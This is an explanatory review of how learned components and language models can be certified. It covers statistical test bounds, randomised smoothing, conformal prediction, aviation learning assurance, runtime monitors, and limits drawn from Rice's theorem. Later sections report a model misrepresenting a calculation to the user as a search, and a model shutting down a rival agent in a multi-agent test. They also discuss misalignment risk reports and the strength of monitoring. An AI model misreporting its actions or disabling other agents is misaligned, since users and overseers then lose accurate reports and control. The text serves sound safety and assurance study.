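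A lender could thus attach a proven reason to a decision after a few minutes of computing. The speedup comes from having a separate small network for each input, so it does not extend to Steerling-8B or the weight-sparse transformers, whose layers mix their inputs.

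## The case for statistical bounds from testing

Advocates of statistical testing point out that people already accept many things on measured failure rates. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and manufacturers rate ball bearings by the running time that 90 percent of them survive. A buyer could accept a trained model in the same way, by running it on many representative inputs and counting the failures. This method works for a network of any size or design, including language models that no verifier can handle.

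### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a component fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so large that this chance is below 5 percent, a clean run would take unusual luck, so testers who see one can reject that value of p with 95 percent confidence. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

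(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 99.9 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

A target of at most one failure in 1,000 uses therefore requires about 3,000 tests without a failure, which takes little effort for most learned components. Testers who want to allow for one failure need about 4,700 tests. If the developers retrain the component after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier tests examined a different function.

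Confidence of 95 percent means that a component that misses the target has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. The probability that a passing component meets the target is different, because it also depends on how likely the component was to meet the target before the test.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

For aviation's target of about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, the same rule requires three billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000.

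Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary programs, before modern machine learning, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used an even stricter target of a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see one copy of such a system fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies.

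Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Strong prior beliefs could make up for a shorter test, but to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins. The aviation target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

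Butler and Finelli also examined shortcuts. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extend the trend. For one program, the trend predicted that the failure rate would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Another is to have three teams write the same program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same data would probably also share many of their failures.

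Learned components do have one advantage, because testers can often run them much faster than in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that the million-year test would take 16 months if the system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. Collision avoidance is partly like this, since dangerous encounters are rare and computers can simulate millions of them. Ten million simulated encounters without a failure would put the failure rate below 3 in 10 million per encounter. However, testers need a way to judge whether each output was right, and the simulated encounters have to resemble real ones.

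According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Measuring a language model on real conversations

Developers of language models can test on a large scale because they hold records of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a candidate model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared the forecast rates of misbehaviour with those observed after each release.

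The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

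OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur about 5,000 times daily.

### Randomised smoothing

A low failure rate on ordinary inputs is little protection against an attacker, who will look for the rare input that fails. Randomised smoothing uses sampling to cover every small change to a given input, without the layer-by-layer calculations of a verifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the standard version for images:

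1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on a small batch of copies and note the most common answer, A.
3. Run it on a much larger second batch, and use the number of votes for A to compute a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. If p is not above one half, abstain.
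4. Otherwise, report the answer A and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The radius follows from how much the noisy copies overlap. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by d as well. For a small d, the old and new clouds largely coincide, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and that its vote for A drops from p to

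Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. In the example, a shift of 0.5 could lower the vote from 99 percent to 91 percent at worst.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can turn one black pixel white or change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

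The guarantee applies to a new classifier that answers by majority vote over noisy copies of an image. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, this classifier gives the same answer to every image within the radius of the tested image, with a probability of at least 99.9 percent. The remaining probability, at most 0.1 percent, is the chance that random noise in the test led to a false guarantee. The guarantee does not cover a single run of the original network without noise, and the certified answer may be wrong. In use, the majority also has to be estimated from a sample. With 100 copies per image, the classifier abstained on 12 percent of images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

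Noise makes images harder to classify, so a larger radius costs accuracy. On ImageNet, the best noise level for each radius gave these results:

| Radius | Standard accuracy | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. The zero-failure bound limits this method too. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, testers can only conclude that p is at least 1 − 6.9/100,000, which caps the radius at just under 4σ.

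A model that writes text has no fixed list of classes over which to take a majority vote. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using a second model to classify the replies. In one test, LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads images and text, received the same harmful request with each of many noisy copies of an image, and the second model labelled each reply harmful or harmless. If most replies are harmless, the certified radius is the minimum amount by which an attacker must alter the image to change the majority. With 100 copies, certification took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors and gave about half the radius obtained with 10,000 copies. Some requests could not be certified because the model mostly complied with them.

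Seferis and colleagues also prove that the radius remains valid as long as the judge errs less than half the time. Their proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to misjudge harmful and harmless replies. A judge that often misses harmful replies but rarely flags harmless ones could inflate the vote and make the radius too large.

That certificate covers changes to the image while the text stays fixed. Changes to text are harder to certify because words have no equivalent of a slight change in brightness. Researchers mask or replace words at random and certify the model's output against changes to a limited number of words. *CluCERT* (2025) describes such work as limited and notes that running a large language model as many times as this requires takes a lot of computation.

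Certificates for text and images cannot simply be combined either. A harmless caption and a harmless picture may together make a hateful meme, and an attacker who changes both can flip a filter's decision while staying within the limit for each. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate for safety filters. It guarantees that the smoothed filter will keep flagging an input after any change of up to d words or word pieces, combined with any change to the image within a given radius.

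### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, fixes the error rate in advance and lets the model give more than one answer when it is unsure. For example, the developers of a camera system that labels objects on the ground set aside 99 labelled images that were not used in training. They score each image as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label, so a high score means the network did badly. They then sort the scores and pick the 90th smallest, say 0.85.

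For a new image, the system outputs every label whose score would be at most 0.85, meaning every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives 0.70 to "runway", 0.20 to "taxiway" and 0.10 to "road", the output is the set {runway, taxiway}. In general, with n images set aside and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

Pr(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

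The proof needs no assumption about the network. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score for the true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label.

This probability is an average over both the images that developers might have set aside and the inputs the system receives. With one particular set of 99 images, the real rate will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90 percent. The rate can also differ between kinds of input. For example, if a fifth of the images show fog, the system's label sets could contain the true label for every clear image and only half of the foggy ones, and the overall rate would still be 90 percent. A pilot relying on that figure in fog would get a rate of only 50 percent.

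A poor network can satisfy conformal prediction's guarantee by producing sets too large to be useful. Very low target error rates can also make the sets too large. For a target of one in a billion, developers need about a billion labelled examples. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list of calibration scores, so the set has to include every label. The method also needs a list of candidate answers, so it suits classifiers better than models that write free text.

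### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If a failure has a probability far below 1/n, n ordinary tests will almost always miss it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that finding no failures therefore cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Since 2024, researchers have adapted several methods from statistics and physics to estimate probabilities below 1/n.

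Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure occurs by sampling from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful reply once in a million attempts, and testers build an altered version that gives it once in ten. They sample from the altered version and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, here 1/100,000. The average is 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method with a deliberately unsafe model as the altered version. The estimate is usually too low if the altered version hardly ever produces some kinds of failure that the original can produce. A good altered version is also hard to train, as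 *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, because ordinary sampling supplies almost no examples of the failure.

Splitting methods reach a rare event through a chain of more likely ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study prompts that make a model write extremely long replies. The method starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction that produced the longest replies, generates variations whose replies are at least as long, and repeats. If each round keeps one prompt in ten, an event that takes four rounds to reach has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate such probabilities, and the method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals. But the prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and Eshra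 and colleagues warn that the results are not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single reply. Its method uses the model's internal activity to estimate which partly written replies are heading towards the failure, and takes more samples from those.

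A third approach extrapolates from milder cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observed that a query which the model normally refuses may still get a harmful reply once in many attempts. They measured this probability for each query in a small test set and looked at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. If p is the highest probability to expect among n queries, then approximately

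−log(−log p) = A·log n + B

They fitted A and B to the ten riskiest queries in the test set and extended the line. Misuse forecasts extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their test sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

These methods produce estimates, whereas the 3/n rule gives a limit that holds for any component. Each estimate relies on an assumption the tests cannot confirm, such as that the altered model covers every kind of failure or that the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, because generating billions of queries would cost too much. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to extending trends in bug removal, since a statistical model that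 is accurate for moderate failure rates may be wrong for very low ones, and no feasible experiment would reveal the error. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy. For now, the estimates are more useful for comparing models and finding failures to fix than for certifying a rate of one in a billion.

### The assumption about future inputs

A failure rate measured by testing applies to future use only if future inputs resemble the test inputs, including in any conditions that might trigger a dormant behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Conformal prediction requires new inputs to come from the same source as the examples set aside, and Jones and colleagues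 assume that test queries and real queries follow the same distribution. OpenAI's replayed conversations came from users of an older model, who may ask different things of a more capable one. A smoothing certificate for a single image does not depend on this assumption, because the testers generate the noise themselves. A buyer would still have to make the assumption to use the table's 49 percent as an estimate of how many of next year's images will get a correct answer and a certificate.

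## The case for assuring the development process and the surrounding system

A statistical bound holds only if future inputs resemble the tested ones, and it cannot ensure that they will. Many safety engineers therefore specify the conditions in which a component may operate, and build a system around it that reacts when those conditions end. They do not expect any single certificate to be enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of certification methods for machine learning, which found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and restrictions on a system's design each meet only some certification objectives.

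Engineers can instead control how developers make the component, limit where it may act, and surround it with simpler parts that they can verify. They then argue in an assurance case that the whole system is acceptably safe. Aviation regulators have worked out this approach in detail, although most of their rules for learned components are still drafts.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended conventional software assurance to machine learning under the name *learning assurance*. Its March 2024 concept paper defines this as the planned and systematic actions taken to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, be robust, and generalise well, meaning that it performs adequately on inputs that were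 not in its training data.

The underlying process came from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, on a camera system for landing guidance. A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, studied a camera system that detects other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, call the process W-shaped. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which descends from requirements to code and rises again through the tests. The W adds a second V for learning. For a camera that has to find a runway, the steps are roughly these:

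1. Engineers write the requirements for the whole system and derive those for the network, such as how precisely it must locate the runway.
2. They collect and label images, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They decide which kinds of network to try, how to measure success and how to choose between candidates.
4. They train the candidates, compare them on the validation images and pick one.
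5. They run the chosen network on the test images and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check it again there, including its speed, its memory use and whether it is still as accurate.
8. They check independently that the data matched the requirements and that everyone used the data correctly.

After these steps, engineers verify the requirements of the complete system in the conventional way.

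Some of the steps keep the evidence valid. If developers tried 50 networks on the test images and kept the best, its score would partly reflect luck, and a bound calculated as if they had tested only one network would be wrong. Cima and colleagues therefore say that developers must carefully control any use of the test set to compare models. The second round of checks is needed because a network can behave differently on the aircraft's computer, for instance because of rounding.

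The operating domain determines which data the developers need. For the runway camera, it might specify permitted ranges for distance, approach angle, visibility and the height of the sun. EASA wants evidence that the data represent this domain and that no safety gaps exist within it. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one approach EASA suggests is to divide the domain into small boxes and examine how much data each contains and how stable the model is there. With four conditions and ten ranges for each, there are 10,000 boxes, and a developer could plausibly collect images for all of them, but with ten conditions there are 10 billion. The developers may also have left out a condition that matters, such as standing water on the runway, and filling every box would not reveal the omission.

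EASA acknowledges that experience with these methods is limited and that it does not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. It therefore plans at first to limit components trained on labelled examples to assurance level C or below, which excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. Developers must also freeze the model before approval, so it cannot keep learning in flight. Because of the limits on criticality, developers do not have to demonstrate failure rates near one in a billion, which no feasible test can do. These limits would probably also exclude the collision-avoidance networks, since a wrong turn could cause a collision.

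### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

Runtime assurance pairs the learned component with a simpler fallback that engineers have verified by conventional means. A monitor checks whether the running system stays within set limits and switches control from the learned component to the fallback when it does not.

Suppose a learned controller is steering a drone towards a wall, and the drone can fly at up to 20 metres per second. A monitor can hand control to a fallback that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which stops the drone within 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to react, the drone covers up to 10 metres more. A monitor that hands over control 55 metres from the wall therefore stops the drone at least 5 metres short of it.

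This proof does not refer to the network, so it holds whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion, and even if an attacker has tampered with them, as long as the network cannot interfere with the monitor. Developers can also retrain the network without repeating the proof. The proof assumes that the distance sensor is accurate, the brakes work as specified and the drone cannot exceed its top speed.

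The guarantee covers only the property that the monitor checks. If the monitor checks only that a drone won't hit a wall, the drone may still stop so often without good reason that it is useless. The system also needs a fallback that is safe from every state in which a handover can occur. An airliner a few seconds from touchdown has fewer options than a drone, which can stop in mid-air.

A monitor for a camera system has a harder job, because no simple instrument measures whether an image belongs to the operating domain. The monitor may compare the image, or the network's activations, with those from training, and flag anything too unusual. Cima and colleagues treat such a check as an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. But the check is usually statistical, and it may itself be a trained model, so it needs evidence of its own. The chance that a failure gets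 through is

Pr(undetected failure) = Pr(component fails) × Pr(monitor misses it, given that the component fails)

If the network fails in one landing in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100 of those failures, an undetected failure occurs once in 100,000 landings. To reduce that to one in a billion, the monitor must miss no more than one failure in a million. By the 3/n rule, testers would need to see it catch about three million failures without a miss. At one failure per 1,000 landings, that would take about three billion landings, as many as testing the whole system directly. A domain monitor can make a system much safer, but it does not make extremely low failure rates easier to demonstrate unless testers can produce realistic failures on purpose.

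Engineers cannot estimate the rate of undetected failures by multiplying the component's failure rate by the monitor's average miss rate, because the same conditions may affect both. For example, glare that prevents the network from detecting the runway may also cause a monitor that uses the same camera to classify the image as normal. Engineers need to measure the monitor's miss rate on cases in which the component fails.

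Many systems would hand control to a pilot rather than to another program. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. A pilot who has had nothing to do for an hour may need longer to take over than the situation allows.

### A monitor that knows every fault

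The collision-avoidance table allows a much stronger arrangement because it gives the right answer for every stored state. In a *Safety Net*, engineers compare the network with the full table in advance and build a small correction table with the right advisory for every state where the two disagree. In flight, the system issues the correction table's advisory if the current state is listed there, and otherwise uses the network's answer. The combined system matches the full table at every stored state even if the network is poor, but a worse network needs a larger correction table.

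Christensen and colleagues tested this on simplified open-source versions of horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 units. These networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the table, and the correction tables covered the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal avoidance and more than ten times smaller for vertical avoidance, which is small enough for current avionics.

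The guarantee applies only at the points stored in the table, but real encounters nearly always fall between them. To cover the points in between, an earlier Safety Net divided the space of encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check the network's advice throughout each one. It stored the table's answer for any box where the verifiers could not confirm the advice. Its guarantee covered continuous regions, but only for one vertical timing and one fixed speed for each aircraft. Full collision-avoidance systems also have up to 10,000 times more states than the simplified ones Christensen and colleagues used, so the resources a complete version would need are still unknown. The method also requires a table of correct answers, which a runway camera does not have.

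### The assurance case

Someone still has to connect this evidence to the claim that the aircraft is safe. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work that built an assurance case for the ACAS Xu Safety Net in Goal Structuring Notation, a format for drawing such arguments as diagrams. Its central argument is that the table is the specification, so exact agreement with the table amounts to a test of every requirement. A simplified case of this kind could contain the following claims:

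| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The table gives safe advice | Simulated encounters | Real intruders behave differently from simulated ones |
| The system matches the table at every stored state | Exhaustive comparison | The comparison ran on a different processor from the aircraft's |
| Its advice is also acceptable between stored states | Proofs about whole boxes | The proofs cover only some speeds |
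| It receives correct positions and speeds | Sensor tests | A sensor fault misleads the network and the correction table together |

Exhaustive comparison is very strong evidence, but it supports only the second claim. If a reviewer is 99 percent confident in each of the four claims, the probability that all of them are true could be as low as 96 percent. The reviewer must also judge whether a fifth claim is missing. An assurance case makes these judgements visible so others can challenge them, but it cannot replace them with a calculation.

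### What explanations add to certification

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at the right time. Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators want a detailed account of the model's inner workings to relate inputs to outputs and find where the model performs badly. A pilot or air traffic controller needs enough information to anticipate the system's behaviour and understand its advice in time to act on it.

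EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet all of its objectives, and it has separate measures to reduce the remaining risk. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it says that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work in aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The drone example is the best answer to this demand, because nobody has to understand the controller to prove that the drone will stop. The pilots' case is stronger for a camera system, where the monitor might fail on the same inputs as the network and an investigator would want to know why both failed.

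People who work on certification expect explanations to help developers more than certifiers. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. All of them considered transparency important for developing safe AI. They thought explanation methods could reveal biases and errors, help developers understand their data, and show whether a model's reasoning was plausible. But they saw little potential for these methods to assure that a system is safe, because certification needs complete and correct information. Practitioners often used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, because it was free and easy to apply, even though they doubted its reliability.

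The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and already worked on these topics, so the study cannot show how common their opinions are. But their reasoning holds up without a larger sample. An explanation that reveals one real fault is useful even if it is wrong elsewhere, but a certifier can rely on it to show that no faults remain only if it is right everywhere. Some standards give explanations a larger role. Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends analysing whether a model's decisions are based on relevant data, and that developers could use this analysis as a pass-or-fail test.

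#### Checking an interpretability requirement through records

A requirement that a model "shall be interpretable" is hard to verify because there is no agreed way to measure interpretability. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) propose replacing this requirement with requirements to keep specific records of the model's history. An inspector can check whether each record exists, and if they all do, Vonderhaar and colleagues consider the interpretability requirement met.

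Vonderhaar and colleagues' first example is a linear regression, a straight line fitted to data. The requirements are to save the training data, the test data, the steps used to clean them and the formula for the line. They reproduced the original program's line in a spreadsheet by following these records. Their second example is a classifier too complex to work through by hand. For it, they also save the selected input features and a set of counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to an input that would alter the answer.

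The first example gives a reader the means to understand the model, but mainly because a straight line is easy to understand. Developers could complete the same kind of checklist for a language model with billions of weights. An inspector could confirm that they had saved every weight and training document, and still have no idea how the model produces an answer. The requirements include no task for a reader to perform or score to reach, so meeting them does not certify comprehension.

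The records are still useful. Vonderhaar and colleagues present them as the information that interpretability methods need, and an accident investigator could do little without them. To cover comprehension as well, the requirement could include a test in which engineers who have studied the model for an hour must correctly predict its output on at least 45 of 50 new cases.

### Rules and standards still in draft

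EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI, on 10 November 2025. The rules set general specifications for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them under human oversight (Level 2). Halldale quotes EASA as saying that organisations will have to define an operating domain for each system, show that their data represent that domain, monitor performance in service and keep traceable records. The proposal also initially limits how critical these systems can be and forbids them from learning during operation.

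On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper. EASA says the draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with the responsible person at a distance or absent. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August. The comment period for the November proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses as of 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

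The industry standard on how to comply is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and gives a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The first version covers only models that are trained on labelled data and do not change in use, up to level C. It leaves out human factors and information security, so developers will need other guidance on what to explain to pilots.

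The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, makes similar demands of high-risk AI in many other fields. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limitations. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and says robustness may be achieved through backup and fail-safe plans, among other means. Neither article sets a numerical threshold or requires anyone to understand how the model computes its answers. These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to those in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028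 at the latest.

In aviation, the Act takes effect through the sector's own law. EASA wrote its November proposal in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so an aircraft manufacturer will encounter them mainly as EASA rules.

### Assurance cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable language models have started to publish arguments that resemble assurance cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models acting against human intentions in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

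Outside review has shown that such a case can be weak. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, but it did not find that the risk was high.

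Anthropic's next risk report, of 14 August 2026, covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The Japanese news site ITmedia reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against human intentions) from "very low" to "low", partly because of how its models behaved in tests. In one test, several AI agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

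METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which correspond to the surrounding system and the development process in aviation. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

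The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited resembles EASA's cap on criticality, since both rely on limiting how much harm a failure could do. But EASA can keep its cap until the evidence improves, while AI developers make their models more capable with every release. Each new model therefore weakens the argument, and developers have to rely more on safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

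## The case that no general guarantee is possible

Better evidence about particular models could answer METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk report, but it could not answer a more general claim that some theorists make. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, but argues that nobody can reliably guarantee how a complex AI system will behave in open-ended use. The argument relies on theorems about what one program can determine about another. The classical theorems are beyond dispute, but some conclusions people draw from them go further than the proofs.

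### Rice's theorem

In 1953 H. G. Rice proved that no program can decide any non-trivial property of program behaviour, where deciding means stopping with a correct yes or no for every program it is given. A program's behaviour is which outputs it gives for which inputs, and a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem applies to "never outputs a forbidden command" but not to "has fewer than 100 lines", which is a property of the program's text that anyone can check by counting.

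The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for forbidden commands. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, they could write a new program that first simulates M on w, without passing on any of its output, and then issues a forbidden command. The new program issues the command exactly when M stops on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Therefore, no such checker can exist. A similar construction works for every other non-trivial property of behaviour. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that interact with an environment by treating the agent and its environment as one program.

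The theorem rules out a single checker that handles every program, but we can still prove properties of particular programs. A program that ignores its input and prints 0 clearly never issues a forbidden command, and the braking monitor in the drone example comes with a proof that holds for any controller.

### Safety, trust and general intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to an AI system that answers questions. They call a system safe if it never gives a false answer, though it may reply "don't know". The system is trusted if people assume, for whatever reason, that it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI.

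Their first example is the task of judging whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they stop on every input. In the simplest version, the system A always finishes and never acts at random. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that works as follows:

run A on the code of G; if A answers "well-behaved", loop forever; otherwise, stop.

If A output "well-behaved", G would loop forever, and if A output "not well-behaved", G would stop, so either answer would be false. A safe system therefore has to output "don't know", and then G stops. Someone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to conclude that G is well-behaved, and so solve a problem that A cannot. The full proof also covers systems that act at random or sometimes never finish. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, for finding paths through graphs, and for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities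 instead of definite answers.

These definitions do not match what an engineer needs. A system that solved every problem except G would not count as an AGI, although that failure would not matter to a buyer. G also contains a copy of A, so a different system could give the right answer without contradicting itself. And the theorem assumes that A is trusted, so it has no bearing on whether anyone could prove that A is safe. It does show that a system that never gives a false answer must sometimes abstain, even on questions that others can settle. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result does not exclude systems that are safe, trusted and general in a looser, practical sense.

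### Guarantees for systems that change themselves

Systems that rewrite their own code are harder to certify, since a certificate for one version may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing their behaviour.

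In this paper, a safety property is a set of input-output functions that count as safe, and an update rule is a program that takes the system's present code and returns the next version. The central theorem assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe after an update, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an update changes its status as safe or unsafe.

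The result follows from Rice's theorem because "the update leaves the status unchanged" is a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. The program without any output has this property, and the safe program that the update makes unsafe does not.

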